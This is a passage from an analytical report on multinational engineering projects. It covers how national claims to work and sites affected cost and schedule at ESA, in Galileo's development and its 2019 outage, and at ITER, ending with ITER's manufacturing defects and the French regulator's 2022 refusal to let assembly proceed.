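Another researcher, Walker, who had studied the Tornado, a combat aircraft built by Britain, Germany and Italy, thought such estimates understated the extra cost. Walker also doubted that longer production runs would bring the expected savings, because governments often cut their orders. Duplicate assembly lines and design compromises can reduce the savings further. When Britain and France tried to agree on a combat aircraft that suited both air forces, the estimated development cost rose from $560 million to $840 million.

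Muller's own evidence is a single detailed case, the communication satellites that nine countries developed through ESRO and then ESA for more than $400 million. He used unpublished agency documents and interviews to examine how the governments made decisions, the agency managed the work and firms divided it. He concluded that the joint programme was less efficient than a national programme in France, Britain or West Germany would have been, but probably more efficient than working alone for smaller countries with less experienced firms. The extra cost came from slow decisions, close supervision of contractors, travel and coordination, and juste retour, which brought in weaker firms.

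Muller argues that under juste retour the smaller countries largely paid for their own weaker firms, so the larger countries had little reason to object to that part of the cost. Some of the other inefficiencies also shrank as the partners learned to work together.

These findings are limited because Muller had to judge what an equivalent national satellite system would have cost, since nobody built one. He does not put a figure on the difference. He calls the study exploratory and intended it to produce hypotheses for others to test. It also concerns satellites that countries wanted partly to end their dependence on American suppliers, which made them more willing to accept extra cost.

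In the late 1970s ESA planned H-SAT, a larger satellite for broadcasting television, which European firms hoped to sell around the world. France and Germany now wanted ESA to choose contractors without any geographical rule, because buyers would not pay extra to support weaker firms. The members could not agree and abandoned H-SAT. France and Germany built a television satellite together, and the other members went ahead with a separate one.

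## Galileo, 1999 to 2021: a satellite system held up by its ground sites

A generation after ESA's members abandoned H-SAT, European governments were again arguing over a shared satellite system, and this time much of the argument was about buildings on the ground. Galileo is the European Union's civilian satellite navigation system, an alternative to the American GPS. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own position, and a receiver calculates its location from how long the signals take to arrive. Control centres on the ground steer the satellites and calculate the orbit and clock data they broadcast. Unlike a satellite in orbit, a control centre has a host state, and it offers skilled work for decades.

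Under the plan of November 2000, engineers would develop and test the first satellites by 2005, and commercial service would start in 2008. The EU and ESA would each pay about half the development cost. Private companies would then pay at least two-thirds of the cost of deploying the full system, in return for the right to run it (a concession). From 2003 to 2006, a temporary body, the Galileo Joint Undertaking, was responsible for supervising development and negotiating the concession.

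The best account of what went wrong is the European Court of Auditors' *The management of the Galileo programme's development and validation phase* (2009). The EU's auditors read the files and interviewed officials, companies and government representatives in 2007 and 2008. The audit is therefore good evidence about who decided what and when, but weaker evidence about what would have happened if governments had agreed sooner. Many of its cost figures came from ESA, which ran the technical work and had some reason to blame overruns on governments.

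### Two delays over national shares

EU ministers disagreed about Galileo's military use and private funding, so they did not approve its development until March 2002, 15 months late. ESA's members then argued about their shares of the industrial work until May 2003. SpaceRef's *Galileo* reports that 13 of them were ready to accept a compromise in December 2002, but Germany and Spain were not.

Development therefore started 29 months late, and the ESA talks took up about the last 14 of them. ESA calculated that the late start added €142 million to the cost, including €41 million for a second test satellite. Galileo had to secure its radio frequencies by June 2006, and with so little time left the managers did not want to rely on one satellite. The first satellite secured the frequencies after its launch in December 2005, and the second did not fly until April 2008.

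The second delay came in 2005. The two groups of companies competing for the concession proposed that spring to merge, and the Joint Undertaking agreed in June. The merger probably made the argument over sites worse, because the companies and their governments now had to agree on a single list. As rivals, the groups could each have proposed their own sites, and the Joint Undertaking could have chosen the better bid.

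The European Court of Auditors found that some governments blocked both the concession talks and the technical work from July to December 2005. They disagreed about which companies should belong to the merged group and where to put its headquarters, the control centres and the ground stations. In October the Commission appointed a former commissioner, Karel Van Miert, as mediator. In its announcement, reprinted in *Jacques Barrot appoints Karel Van Miert as facilitator for Galileo* (Times Higher Education, 2005), the Commission attributed the delay partly to "the complexity of the industrial organisation". But in its reply to the auditors it accepted that disagreements among member states had stalled the work. It disputed much of the rest of the audit, so its agreement on this point makes the finding fairly secure.

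### Who got what in December 2005

Van Miert's mediation produced an agreement on 5 December. Via Satellite's *Germany Gains More Work Under New Galileo Agreement* (2005) gives the main terms.

| Country | What it received |
|---|---|
| Germany | A control centre, a centre for evaluating the system's performance, and a place in the merged group for a consortium of German companies |
| Italy | A control centre and a performance evaluation centre |
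| France | The concession company's headquarters, in Toulouse |
| Britain | The operating company, in London, under the management of the satellite firm Inmarsat |
| Spain | Backup facilities for the control centres, and facilities for safety applications |

The two control centres were to be identical, each equipped to control the satellites and produce the navigation data, but each would take the lead on one of these jobs. According to the auditors' report, Italy would lead on satellite control and Germany on navigation data. The report probably has these roles reversed, because *Germany and Italy to operate Galileo control centres* (2005), a press release from the German space centre DLR, announced that DLR's site at Oberpfaffenhofen, near Munich, would operate the satellites for at least 20 years. The partners also agreed to install a third set of equipment for each job, presumably in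 Spain.

The dispute delayed the programme by four and a half months. The delay and the changes needed to carry out the agreement cost €103 million in total, which the European Court of Auditors did not split between the delay and the extra equipment. France and Britain gained less than they had expected because the offices they had won were for a concession company that never got its contract.

### How much of the overrun came from national claims

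By 2008 the estimated cost of development and validation had risen from €1.1 billion to €2.1 billion, and the expected finish had slipped from 2005 to 2010. The European Court of Auditors gave figures for several causes.

| Cause | Extra cost, € million | Connection with national claims |
|---|---|---|
| Starting 29 months late | 142 | About half of the delay |
| The 2005 dispute and settlement | 103 | Direct |
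| Reorganising the industrial contracts from 2007 | 350 | Partial |
| ESA's additional costs, partly for the longer schedule | 194 | Indirect at most |
| Security requirements added in 2004 | 120 | None apparent |

Some of these items may overlap, so their sum would be unreliable. The 2005 dispute accounts for only about a tenth of the €1 billion overrun. If national claims had caused everything in the first three rows, their share would be nearly 60%, which is almost certainly too high.

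The €350 million is the hardest figure to interpret. In 2000 Europe's leading space companies had formed a joint venture to act as the main contractor, and governments had agreed among themselves where its headquarters would be and how it would divide the work. ESA reported that the venture chose subcontractors to satisfy "self-imposed industrial distribution constraints" rather than to save money or time. ESA also blamed poor management and unclear decision-making. In theory ESA's return formula covered only the half of the budget that came through ESA, but the auditors pointed out that nobody could apply it to half of an indivisible project. In December 2007 ESA took over as main contractor, which gave it the kind of control over firms that the inquiry into Europa's last flight had recommended for ELDO's Secretariat.

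The argument over ground sites cannot have caused most of Galileo's five-year delay. Technical development was already about three years late by October 2004, before the two groups merged. ESA's talks on industrial shares and the 2005 dispute together took about a year and a half, and other problems might have held up the work in those months anyway.

### The failed concession and weak supervision

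The concession would probably have failed wherever the control centres were built. GPS signals were free, so nobody could predict what Galileo would earn. The companies also refused to take responsibility for faults in a design that ESA had supervised, although many of them had worked on it. And there was no established way to insure against accidents caused by wrong positions.

The Commission had never estimated what Galileo would cost under ordinary public procurement, so the Joint Undertaking had no figure to compare with the companies' offer. After the merger it had no rival bid either. The Joint Undertaking kept postponing the deadline by a year and reporting good progress until the talks collapsed in early 2007. The months lost from the concession talks in 2005 therefore mattered little, and the damage came from stopping the technical work at the same time.

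Supervision was weak too. ESA sat on the board of the Joint Undertaking, which was supposed to supervise ESA, and that board could act only by consensus. According to the European Court of Auditors, the Commission took no significant corrective action until March 2007. The Commission called the audit "overly negative", but its reply that the Joint Undertaking was not designed to be a strong programme manager supports the auditors' complaint more than it rebuts it.

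### Public money and open tenders

In autumn 2007 EU governments and the European Parliament decided that the EU would pay for the rest of Galileo. The estimated cost of building the system had risen from €3.3 billion to €5.6 billion. The public share had risen from €1.8 billion to the whole amount, because there was no longer any private money. The Commission became programme manager and ESA its purchasing agent, under EU procurement rules that do not include juste retour.

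Governments still cared who got the work. In November 2007 FlightGlobal attributed the financing problem to a perceived inequality in the shares of Germany, France and Italy. In July 2008 the Commission invited companies to compete for six packages, covering system support, satellites, launches, operations and the two kinds of ground equipment. Splitting the work this way gave firms from several countries a chance to win a contract, which may have made open competition easier for governments to accept. In June 2009 ESA expected to sign all six contracts by the end of the year, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Auditors is highly critical of initial Galileo management* (2009).

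The new arrangement, which removed juste retour, did not get Galileo back on schedule, although the old one might have taken even longer. Ministers had aimed to deploy the full system by 2013, but initial services began only in December 2016. By then the programme was eight years behind its original plan, according to Inside GNSS's *European Court of Auditors Says Galileo Should Try Harder*, which reported on a later audit.

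The effect of open tendering on prices is also unclear. The estimated cost of deployment had risen from €2.15 billion to €3.4 billion by May 2007, more than a year before the first tender, so the new rules did not cause that increase. For the same reason, the estimate is not evidence of whether competition later saved money.

### The outage of July 2019

On 10 July 2019 a fault during an upgrade of the ground equipment interrupted Galileo's navigation and timing services for six days (European Parliament, 2021). The search-and-rescue service kept working (Air & Cosmos International, *Europe deprived of the Galileo signal*). Devices could generally switch to GPS or to Glonass, the Russian system (AFP, *Europe's Galileo GPS system back after six-day outage*, 2019), so many phone users may not have noticed.

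The ground system had stopped producing correct orbit and clock data. Hubert's *The July Galileo Outage* explains why this took so long to fix. If a satellite's clock is 3 nanoseconds slow, the satellite seems to be about a metre further away than it is. The control centre therefore has to track a satellite for some time before it can tell a clock error from an orbit error. After a long enough gap, it has to start the whole calculation again.

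Hubert, who helps run an independent project that monitors navigation satellites, lists four problems that coincided. Staff mishandled new equipment during the upgrade. The system that keeps Galileo's reference time behaved abnormally, and it was in an unusual configuration. The backup was unavailable.

The Commission set up an independent inquiry, but the EU classified its findings, according to Hubert, so most of what is public comes from summaries and leaks. The European Parliament lists the same kinds of technical fault and says the inquiry traced them to human factors, the system's complexity, and how Galileo was organised and managed. Hansens reports in *Governance of European Galileo programme on radar of an independent Inquiry Board* that the inquiry found an unclear chain of command, with "too many cooks in the kitchen", citing a document seen by the news agency Agence Europe.

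The European GNSS Agency (GSA), an EU body, was responsible for the service but could not act alone. A source told Hansens that when something went wrong, the GSA called ESA, which asked the Commission for permission and consulted its own engineers before the GSA could go ahead. The inquiry wanted the GSA to have full authority over the service. ESA's director of navigation, Paul Verhoef, conceded that the partners had "lacked the precision to know who was doing what", according to Agence Europe's *Thierry Breton intends to put governance of Galileo programme back in order*.

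Divided responsibility very likely slowed the recovery. Whether it caused the fault is less clear, since a single organisation can also mishandle equipment. Gutierrez notes in *Brussels View* that the US Air Force corrected a GPS data error within six hours in January 2016 and published an explanation the next day. This comparison favours a single operator, but GPS was a much more mature system and the fault was different.

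The two control centres should have limited the damage, but a Commission spokesperson told Gutierrez that the usual redundancy between them was unavailable during the upgrade. According to DLR (2019), the disruption affected equipment at both Oberpfaffenhofen and Fucino, the Italian site. Hubert thinks a working backup would have been the best place to restart from, because it would probably still have had accurate orbit and clock data. Having two centres was sensible, but it could help only if engineers kept one running while upgrading the other.

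Galileo would have needed a second centre as a backup even without the 2005 settlement. The settlement divided the two main jobs between Germany and Italy, which may have contributed to the complexity that the inquiry criticised, though the European Parliament's summary does not make that connection. A simpler arrangement, with one working centre and one backup, could also have failed if engineers had taken the backup out of service at the wrong time.

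Spreading sites among countries also carries the risk that a host country will leave. The programme moved the backup site of Galileo's security monitoring centre from Britain to Spain because Britain had decided to leave the EU. The European Parliament noted that the move kept services running. If Britain had hosted one of the two main control centres, moving it would probably have been much harder.

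## ITER, 1985 to 2026: the site bargain, shared manufacture and rising cost

China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, at Cadarache in southern France. It is a tokamak like JET but much larger, and it should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. Galileo's governments settled their dispute over sites by building two control centres, but ITER was too expensive to build twice.

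Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev called for a joint fusion project in 1985, and planning began in 1988. The United States left a decade later over cost and management and returned in 2003, according to the American Institute of Physics's *ITER Siting Decision Clears One Important Obstacle in Congress* (2005). By then the project had a design, but the governments had not chosen a site.

### Cadarache or Rokkasho

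ITER Organization's *28 June 2005* lists four initial candidate sites: Clarington in Canada, Vandellòs in Spain, Cadarache, and Rokkasho in northern Japan, which already had a uranium enrichment plant. European ministers chose Cadarache over Vandellòs in November 2003. In compensation, Spain got the agency that would buy Europe's share of the components. The Canadian group withdrew in December 2003.

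Ministers met near Washington just before Christmas 2003 and split evenly over the site. China and Russia supported Cadarache, while South Korea and the United States supported Rokkasho. The ministers announced that both sites were "so excellent, in fact, that we need further evaluation".

The technical arguments were fairly weak. ITER Organization's *20 years ago, the ITER site decision* says critics of Cadarache objected to its distance from the port, because the largest components would have to travel about 100 km by land. Earthquake risk also came up, and experts met in Vienna in February and June 2004 but settled nothing. The distance mostly added expense, and Europe later agreed to pay for moving the other members' components from the coast to the site.

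In November 2004 the Europeans suggested that they could build ITER with China and Russia alone. The ITER Organization describes this as part threat and part real prospect. A simple majority could in theory have chosen the site, but the members wanted unanimity because those outvoted would still have had to pay for the reactor and make parts for it.

In May 2005 Europe and Japan agreed on what the host and the losing bidder would each pay and receive, according to the Max Planck Institute of Plasma Physics' *Site agreed on for the ITER international fusion device* (2005). They had not yet announced which of them would host. This may have kept the terms moderate, because a government that could end up in either position has a reason to be fair to both. However, Japan may already have expected to lose. On 28 June, in Moscow, all six members chose Cadarache. Yasuo Shimomura, who led ITER's international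 team, said Japan gave way because more delay would have hurt the whole fusion programme.

### What Japan received

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) and Physics Today's *Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan* (2005) give the main terms.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Construction cost | The host pays 50%, and each of the other five members pays 10% |
| Contracts | Europe passes work worth about 10% of the construction cost to Japan, whose firms then have about 20% |
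| Staff | Japan can provide 20% of the scientists |
| Director-general | Europe supports Japan's candidate |
| Joint projects in Japan | Europe and Japan each contribute €339 million |
| Next reactor | Europe supports Japan as host if the members build a demonstration power plant together |

Times Higher Education's *Lengthy ITER dispute concludes in favour of France* (2005) instead puts the contracts at up to 10% of Europe's own procurement, only about half as much work as the Commission's later figure implies. The Commission's figure is probably more accurate, because it matches the 20% that other reports gave for Japanese industry.

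By the Commission's figure, Japan's return coefficient was about 2 and Europe's about 0.8. The estimated construction cost was €4.57 billion in 2000 prices, so Europe gave up roughly €460 million of contracts. Including the €339 million for projects in Japan, winning the site cost Europe about €800 million, or 17% of the reactor's estimated cost.

Little of this money was wasted, however. ITER still got the components that Japanese firms made, and the projects in Japan included a smaller tokamak, a computing centre and work on a facility for testing materials, all of which fusion researchers needed. A less visible drawback was that the bargain gave one country a claim on the top job, which became a problem later.

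India joined in December 2005, and the shares then added up to 110%. The members solved this by giving Europe 5/11 of the cost (about 45.5%) and each other member 1/11. They kept the extra tenth as a reserve, which they could use only by a unanimous vote in the ITER Council. France pays a fifth of Europe's share, so it contributes as much as the United States or China does.

### Ninety packages from seven members

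ITER's members make most of their contributions in kind. They divided the reactor into about 90 packages, each with its own specification, and allocated each package to one or more members. The members' domestic agencies, such as Europe's Fusion for Energy in Barcelona, order the parts from industry. The ITER Organization, the central team at Cadarache, is responsible for the design, for making the parts fit together, and for assembly. It can send teams to check quality in the members' territories, but it does not sign most of the contracts.

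ELDO's members also placed the contracts for their own parts of a rocket, but they shared one another's overruns, whereas ITER's members normally pay their own. Each package has a fixed value in "ITER units of account", a virtual currency. Fusion for Energy's *Final Accounts 2025* (2026) explains that a member earns this value in stages as it completes the work, whatever the work costs.

Suppose a package is worth 100 units. If the member spends the equivalent of 180, it gets credit for 100 and pays the other 80 itself. If it spends only 70, it keeps the saving. Members also avoid arguing about whether Japanese wages or Russian prices are fair.

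Several members wanted their firms to learn the most advanced techniques, so they divided some components among themselves. By 2013, six members had made more than 420 tonnes of niobium-tin wire for one set of superconducting magnets, about 90% of what the project needed, according to Nuclear Engineering International. China, Europe and Russia shared the production of another type of wire. A single producer would have needed fewer production lines and qualification tests. But wire is probably one of the easier things to divide, because inspectors can test samples from every producer against the same standard. Large steel structures that have to fit together on site are harder to divide.

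Members still bargain over who makes what. A redesign in 2024 called for 48 more gyrotrons, devices that heat the fuel with powerful microwaves. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2025 that Fusion for Energy had offered to supply up to 16 of them if it could pay less in cash. It made the offer partly to strengthen European industry.

### Why the central team struggled to control changes

In 2006 the Commission told European governments that ITER had a "detailed, complete, and fully integrated engineering design". This was too optimistic. Twenty years later Fusion for Energy still says that changes to requirements have been "a major problem" and expects more of them.

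Because the credit for each part was fixed, any design change could cause a dispute. Suppose the central team finds that an opening in the reactor vessel has to move because another member's magnet support is in the way. The firm making the vessel asks for €5 million to alter it. The firm's domestic agency would get no extra credit for paying this, so it asks the central team to pay or argues that the other member should move the support. The central team has little cash because members contribute mostly parts. Meanwhile, the firm either stops work or keeps building to a design known to be wrong.

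*Nuclear physics pull together for fusion*, a commentary on the website of IFPiLM, a Polish fusion institute, describes an "almost endless to-and-fro" between the central team, the members and their suppliers, which had already cost tens of millions of euros. That is a small sum for a project of this size, and the delays probably cost more, because a late component can hold up assembly while the staff still have to be paid.

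The management structure made these problems worse. Each member supplied a deputy director-general, who ran a large department and also acted as that member's representative. A technical disagreement over two members' components could therefore become a dispute between two departments. Osamu Motojima, director-general from 2010, said that nationality had sometimes prevented him from appointing the best people. Robert Iotti, chairman of the ITER Council, replied that Motojima had the power to do so but was not always willing to resist political pressure. Both could be right, since a director-general who depends on seven governments has reason to avoid offending them.

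Formal vetoes do not seem to have been the main obstacle. During construction, Europe has three votes on the Council and the other six members have one each. Ordinary decisions need six of the nine votes, so no member can block one alone. But the Council needs unanimity to change the main management structure, and it could not vote to make the central team a party to contracts the team had not signed.

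### The 2013 assessment and the reforms

The ITER agreement requires an independent management assessment every two years. William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, led the 2013 assessment. Its executive summary, which leaked to the New Yorker, warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". According to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014), the assessors called the leadership weak and found that the central staff did not see the domestic agencies' success as necessary for their own.

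The assessors made 11 recommendations, including a new director-general, fewer senior managers, stronger systems engineering (making all the parts function together) and a realistic schedule. The official completion date was still 2019, which the members had set in 2008, but insiders thought 2023 was more likely.

An Indian team had raised many of the same problems in 2011, with little effect. This time, in February 2014, the Council approved reforms in response to every recommendation. Iotti attributed the difference to a change of attitude on the Council. Pressure over American funding may also have helped, as Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the subcommittee that funded the American share, was threatening to remove the $150 million that the government had requested for the following year.

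Madia's criticism of Motojima also exposed a drawback of the site bargain. Japan had received the right to name the first director-general as compensation for losing Rokkasho, and the other members had let it name the second as well. The members had therefore chosen from a smaller group of candidates than they needed to, though a Japanese director-general was not necessarily a worse choice.

In March 2015 the Council appointed a French director-general, Bernard Bigot, and endorsed his action plan, according to Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*. The most important reform was probably a reserve fund held by the central team, which since 5 March 2015 has paid for changes the team requests. In the reactor vessel example, the agency could now recover its €5 million and would have much less reason to resist the change.

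The fund separated the technical question of whether to make a change from the argument about who should pay. It did not give the central team control over the contracts, and a supplier can still ask a high price for a change. ITER could have had such a fund from 2007, when its agreement entered into force, and leaving it out looks like the clearest avoidable mistake in the original bargain.

### The 2016 and 2024 schedules

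The Council has twice replaced ITER's main schedule since Bigot's appointment, though it adopted the second only as a working plan. Deuterium and tritium, in the last column of the table, are the forms of hydrogen ITER needs to reach full fusion power.

| Date of plan | First operation | Deuterium-tritium operation |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Around 2015 | – |
| 2008 | Around 2019 | – |
| 2016 | December 2025 | 2035 |
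| 2024 | 2035 | 2039 |

The 2016 plan divided the work into four stages, with periods of experiments between rounds of assembly. It was expected to need another €4 billion from the members. "First plasma" in 2025 would have been only a brief, low-energy test before workers resumed installing components. Pietro Barabaschi, who became director-general in 2022 after Bigot's death, calls it "rather symbolic" in Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. He says it had been clear since 2020 that ITER would miss the 2025 date.

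Under the 2024 plan, workers will install more of the machine before switching it on, so the first experiments in 2035 should be scientifically useful. First operation is therefore delayed by ten years, but deuterium-tritium operation by only four, according to IFPiLM's *ITER's new project baseline*. The four-year figure better measures how far the science slipped between the two plans. ITER will still start about 20 years later than was hoped in 2005.

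The 2024 plan also faces legal deadlines. A French decree requires the reactor to operate before April 2037 unless France grants an extension. The ITER agreement expires in 2042 and the Council can extend it by ten years, to 2052, but the plan runs until 2059. The members would presumably have to negotiate a further agreement to finish the research.

### What ITER costs

Nobody can give a reliable total cost for ITER, because each member pays for its own packages in its own currency and at its own prices. The estimate grew from €4.57 billion in 2005 to about €20 billion by 2016, according to *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026). The 2024 plan added about €5 billion.

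Europe's share of the cost is easier to track because Fusion for Energy keeps a running estimate in constant prices. The first two figures below come from Agence Europe's *ITER nuclear fusion project could suffer further delays and cost overruns*, and the third from Fusion for Energy's latest accounts.

| Estimate | Europe's construction cost, € billion in 2008 prices |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 6.6 |
| 2019 | 12.0 |
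| End of 2025 | 16.0 |

The latest figure is equivalent to €23.3 billion in 2025 prices. Fusion for Energy expects to spend €27.6 billion altogether, including some of ITER's operating costs and the projects in Japan.

If the other members' shares cost as much in proportion as Europe's, the whole reactor would cost about €51 billion. This is probably too high, because Europe's figure includes its agency's running costs and some members may have cheaper industries. But in 2014 the US government expected its 9.1% share to cost between $3.9 billion and $6.5 billion, and even the lower estimate implies about $43 billion for the whole project. The members' real spending may therefore be well above the official total.

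GAO found in 2014 that the US government could not set a firm budget for its share, partly because the international schedule was unreliable. In a shared project of this kind, even a careful member cannot make its own budget much more reliable than the joint plan.

### Progress and money in late 2026

Assembly has gone well recently. Workers installed the sixth of the nine modules that form the reactor's ring-shaped core almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). They installed the seventh in 24 hours on 25 and 26 November. The last two should follow by the second quarter of 2027, and every large component for the core is now on site, according to Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026), a report in Korean. It is easier to be early on a schedule that managers drew up only two years ago, but ITER rarely met its earlier schedules.

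ITER's funding is less secure. When Fusion for Energy signed its accounts in May 2026, the Council had still not approved the cost of the 2024 plan. The EU has also cut its contribution for 2021 to 2027 by more than €1 billion, or 19%. The European Court of Auditors doubts whether the EU and France can keep paying the higher bills. It also warns that fusion projects elsewhere could make ITER less relevant before it produces its main results.

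Russia is still a partner in ITER despite European sanctions, and the EU continues to rely on its expertise and technology, as Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports. In-kind supply makes a member hard to remove, because the others would have to find a new maker for its parts. This protects the project from quarrels between governments, but it also limits what they can do when a partner becomes hostile.

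### How much of the trouble came from sharing

The early growth in cost came more from a poor estimate than from disputes between factories. Europe's half of the 2005 estimate was about €2.7 billion in 2008 prices. By 2010, when construction was just beginning, its share had risen to €6.6 billion, roughly two and a half times as much. No later increase was proportionally as large. Sharing the project may still have contributed, because the plan already included duplicate production, and governments trying to win support for a joint project had little reason to question a low figure.

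The pandemic accounts for a much smaller part of the cost. Fusion for Energy estimates that inflation from the pandemic and the war in Ukraine added €224 million in 2008 prices, less than 6% of the €4 billion increase since 2019. The estimate covers higher prices but not the months factories lost, so the pandemic's share of the delay may be larger. But Barabaschi's remark about 2020 suggests the schedule was already in serious trouble when the pandemic began.

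New technology is a stronger explanation. ITER's managers say the 2024 plan was needed because of delays in assembly, difficulty showing the French regulator that the machine would be safe, and repairs to defective parts. Many of the parts were the first of their kind. A single country would probably have had some of these problems too, as the United States did with the Super Collider's magnets.

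JET is the best evidence that sharing out the manufacturing made ITER later and more expensive. Like ITER, JET was a large new tokamak that many governments paid for, but its own team placed the contracts, and it started on time with little cost overrun. ITER is much bigger, uses superconducting magnets and needs a full nuclear licence, so JET's record does not show what ITER would have cost under central control.

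ITER's recent progress makes it harder to blame its delays on in-kind supply alone. Fusion for Energy met 91% of its milestones in 2025, its best result ever, and the members still supply most of the reactor in kind. Part of the improvement may reflect the project's stage, since engineers can settle many questions of fit once the parts are on site, and the reforms probably helped too. Dividing the manufacture still seems to have lengthened the delays considerably, mainly because the members divided an unfinished design and gave the central team too little money to change it.

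## ITER's defects and the French nuclear regulator, 2012 to 2026

When ITER's members chose to build at Cadarache, they also placed the project under France's nuclear safety regulator. The reactor will use radioactive tritium, and its neutrons will make parts of the machine radioactive, so it needs a nuclear licence. Licensing was the job of ASN, the French nuclear safety authority, which became ASNR in 2025 after merging with the institute that had supplied its technical experts. In January 2022 ASN refused to let the project start joining the parts of the reactor vessel. By the end of that year ITER had announced serious defects in two of its main components.

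### French law at an international site

Article 14 of the ITER Agreement requires the ITER Organization, the central team, to observe the host state's laws on nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing and several related subjects. The organization mostly writes its own rules in other areas. According to its *Rules and regulations*, the members made an exception for these subjects because the work is nuclear. CERN, by contrast, writes its own safety rules.

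The ITER Organization is the project's nuclear operator, so it is legally responsible for the safety of the whole installation. It must answer to the regulator even for parts that the members' domestic agencies bought.

A French decree authorised the ITER facility in November 2012. A year later ASN, the nuclear regulator, set hold points for key stages of construction. In 2014 it let the project pour the part of the concrete slab that supports the tokamak, provided that ITER later showed the finished machine would not overload it. The next hold point covers assembly. *The next step in ITER licensing* (Perrier, 2022), by the head of ITER's safety and quality department, explains that the project may not weld the first two sections of the vessel together until ASN agrees, because the step is considered irreversible.

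### Edges out of tolerance

The vacuum vessel, the ring-shaped steel chamber that will contain the fusion reaction, is the first barrier against a release of radioactive material. Its nine sectors weigh about 440 tonnes each. Hyundai Heavy Industries made four of them for South Korea. Ansaldo Nucleare, Westinghouse and Walter Tosto worked on Europe's five, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). India supplied the shielding inside the double walls, and Russia supplied some of the openings.

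A factory makes each sector by welding four segments together, and the heat distorts the steel. In the first three sectors delivered, all from Korea, this left the outer edges further out of position than the specification allowed.

Those edges matter because machines will weld neighbouring sectors together at Cadarache, using steel strips called splice plates to bridge the gaps. Noh, Rodilla Hoyo and colleagues, in *Recovery of ITER Sector Modules from Critical Issues*, explain why irregular edges stop the machines. The thin lip at the bottom of each welding groove varied in thickness, so the machines could not use the same settings along its whole length. The edges also strayed sideways further than the machines could easily follow. In some places there was so little room that the welding head or the inspection tools would have hit the steel.

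The first sector had passed many checks. Since 2015 a joint team from the ITER Organization and the domestic agencies had overseen production of the vessel. Kim, Moon and colleagues report in *Manufacturing Completion of the First ITER Vacuum Vessel Sector* that the team's inspectors worked in the Korean factory alongside Hyundai's staff and two inspectors from an outside body that enforced the French rules on pressure equipment. They checked 45,000 points. The segments were not exactly in position before the final welding, but Hyundai and the joint team went ahead because they thought such heavy, curved parts would be difficult to align more closely. Welding then shifted two of the segments by an average of about 6 mm.

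In April 2020 Nuclear Engineering International reported that the sector had met all of ITER's technical specifications. The project first detected dimensional faults in the vessel sectors that May, according to an inspection letter from ASN (2022), but the ITER Organization still approved the sector's certificate of acceptance on 6 October 2020. A buyer can reasonably accept a part with known faults if it has a plan for dealing with them. But when ASN inspected in February 2022, it found that the project had been slow to start analysing the causes and still had no approved measures to prevent the same faults in the other Korean and European sectors.

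### Cracked cooling pipes

The thermal shields are silver-plated steel panels that fit between the vessel and the superconducting magnets, which work at −269 °C. About 23 km of cooling pipe is welded to the panels. Korea also supplied the shields, according to World Nuclear News' *Korea completes delivery of ITER vessel sectors*.

According to ITER Organization's *Key components to be repaired*, the manufacturer cleaned the panels with hydrochloric acid before plating, and chlorine residues stayed trapped in tiny pockets near the pipe welds. The residues slowly cracked the pipes, which were already under stress from bending and welding. Some cracks went all the way through the roughly 2 mm wall. The ITER Organization mainly blamed the design of the attachments, which made it impossible to wash the residues away. But Noh and colleagues report that the silver on some panels was also thinner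 than the specification required, so inspectors had missed at least one fault in the workmanship.

Tests at Cadarache found the first leaks in late 2021, about a year and a half after delivery. In May 2022 a preliminary analysis pointed to corrosion. That same month, workers lowered the first complete module (a vessel sector, its shield and two magnets) into the assembly pit. By September engineers had found shallow cracks in pipes that were not leaking, and the project decided to replace all the pipes, which meant removing the module from the pit.

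| | Vessel sectors | Thermal shields |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied by | Korea (four), Europe (five) | Korea |
| Reached the site | First sector in August 2020, accepted that October | First leaking part in 2020 |
| Faults first found | May 2020 | November or December 2021 |
| ITER's public account | Briefly in February 2022, fully in November 2022 | November 2022 |
| Main cause, according to ITER | Distortion during welding | Design of the pipe attachments |
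| Repairs finished | September 2026 | July 2026 |

### The inspections of 2021 and the refusal of 2022

ASN was already concerned about quality and openness before it refused permission. In July 2021, its inspectors looked into two accidents from that spring, in which factories in South Korea and Italy had dropped parts of vessel sectors. They also checked how ITER had handled falsified welders' certificates, which had come to light after an ASN alert. ITER took until 20 July to hand over all the documents they had requested on design changes affecting radiation protection, and ASN (2021) reminded ITER of its duties under Article 14.

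In October, ASN's inspectors arrived unannounced and examined records of the faults in the first two sectors. They asked ITER whether its tests of the welding and inspection methods were still valid for edges of the wrong shape. ITER had known about the first faults for well over a year, but according to ASN's annual report they "had not been reported to ASN".

The ITER Organization applied in February 2021 to start assembly, and ASN had a year to decide. In a letter of 25 January 2022, ASN (2022) refused. One reason was that ITER had not shown that its welding methods would work on the misshapen sectors.

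Another concern was the load on the slab, which is 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and more than 1.5 metres thick. ITER's calculations left out recent design changes and the most severe earthquake it had to consider. They also did not account for the slab having already come away from some of the bearings that protect the building from earthquakes.

ASN's remaining concern was the radiation maps, which predict how much radiation people would receive in each part of the buildings. It found that ITER had not properly accounted for materials becoming more radioactive over time, and that the planned number of neutrons exceeded the maximum in the design.

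If the maps show too much radiation in a room, the usual remedy is to add concrete or steel shielding, which increases the load on the slab. ITER therefore could not prove the slab was strong enough until it had finished designing the shielding. ASN asked for a thorough design review, preferably with outside experts, followed by a new application. It also urged ITER not to do anything to the faulty sectors that would be hard to reverse.

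A month later, Perrier publicly gave a milder account, describing the faults as limited and saying that the refusal had not yet affected the schedule. ITER lowered the first module into the pit that May, although the lift was expensive to undo. It understood the hold to forbid only welding, and ASN's report on the year mentions the lift without objecting to it.

### Repairs and licensing in steps

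At first ITER planned to repair the edges inside the pit and make special splice plates to fit them. Engineers then found that they would have little room to work and would struggle to keep the pit clean. ITER dropped the plan because the cracked pipes meant it had to take the module apart anyway. It expected this to cause a delay of about three years.

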